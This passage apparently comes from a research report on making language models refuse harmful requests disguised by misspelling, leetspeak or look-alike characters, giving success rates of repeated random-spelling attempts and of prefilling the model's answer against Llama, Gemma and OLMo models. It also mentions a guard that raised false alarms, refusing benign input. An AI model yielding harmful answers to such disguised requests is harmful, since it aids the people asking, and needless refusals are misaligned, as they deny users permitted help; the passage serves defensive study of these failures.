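Repeated attempts with random spelling were a harder test. After 7,200 attempts per request, Llama 2 7B had given at least one harmful answer to 14 percent of requests, down from 98 percent before the training, and Gemma 2 2B to 12 percent, down from 82 percent. The training gave less protection against someone who can write the first words of the model's answer. In that case, Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers to more than 80 percent of requests.

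### Broad coverage or known distortions

A developer could instead train refusals on each known distortion, such as typos, scrambled letters, leetspeak and look-alike characters, and check each one directly. But people keep inventing new spellings, so no list will cover them all. Training on altered examples can also cause false alarms, as it did in Oblakov and colleagues' guard.

The broad methods have worked on spellings that were not in the training data. Consistency training on retokenized requests protected against random wrong letters, and fail-closed training protected against missing vowels and random respelling. However, OLMo 2's results under the letter search show that protection against random changes does not guarantee protection against deliberately chosen ones. It is probably sensible to start with a broad method, test the model on every known distortion, and add specific training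 where refusals still fail. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model, and none of these experiments directly trained a model to refuse misspelled requests.

Nearly all the evidence comes from small open models. Wolf and colleagues tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Coalson and Hong tested models with up to 14 billion, but none that were trained to reason before answering, and such models may produce refusals differently. The experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that consistency training can work on a commercial model, but it changed the context around a request, not its spelling. It is also unclear how much accuracy a large model would lose. The largest of Wolf and colleagues' three models generally lost the least, but the three come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.
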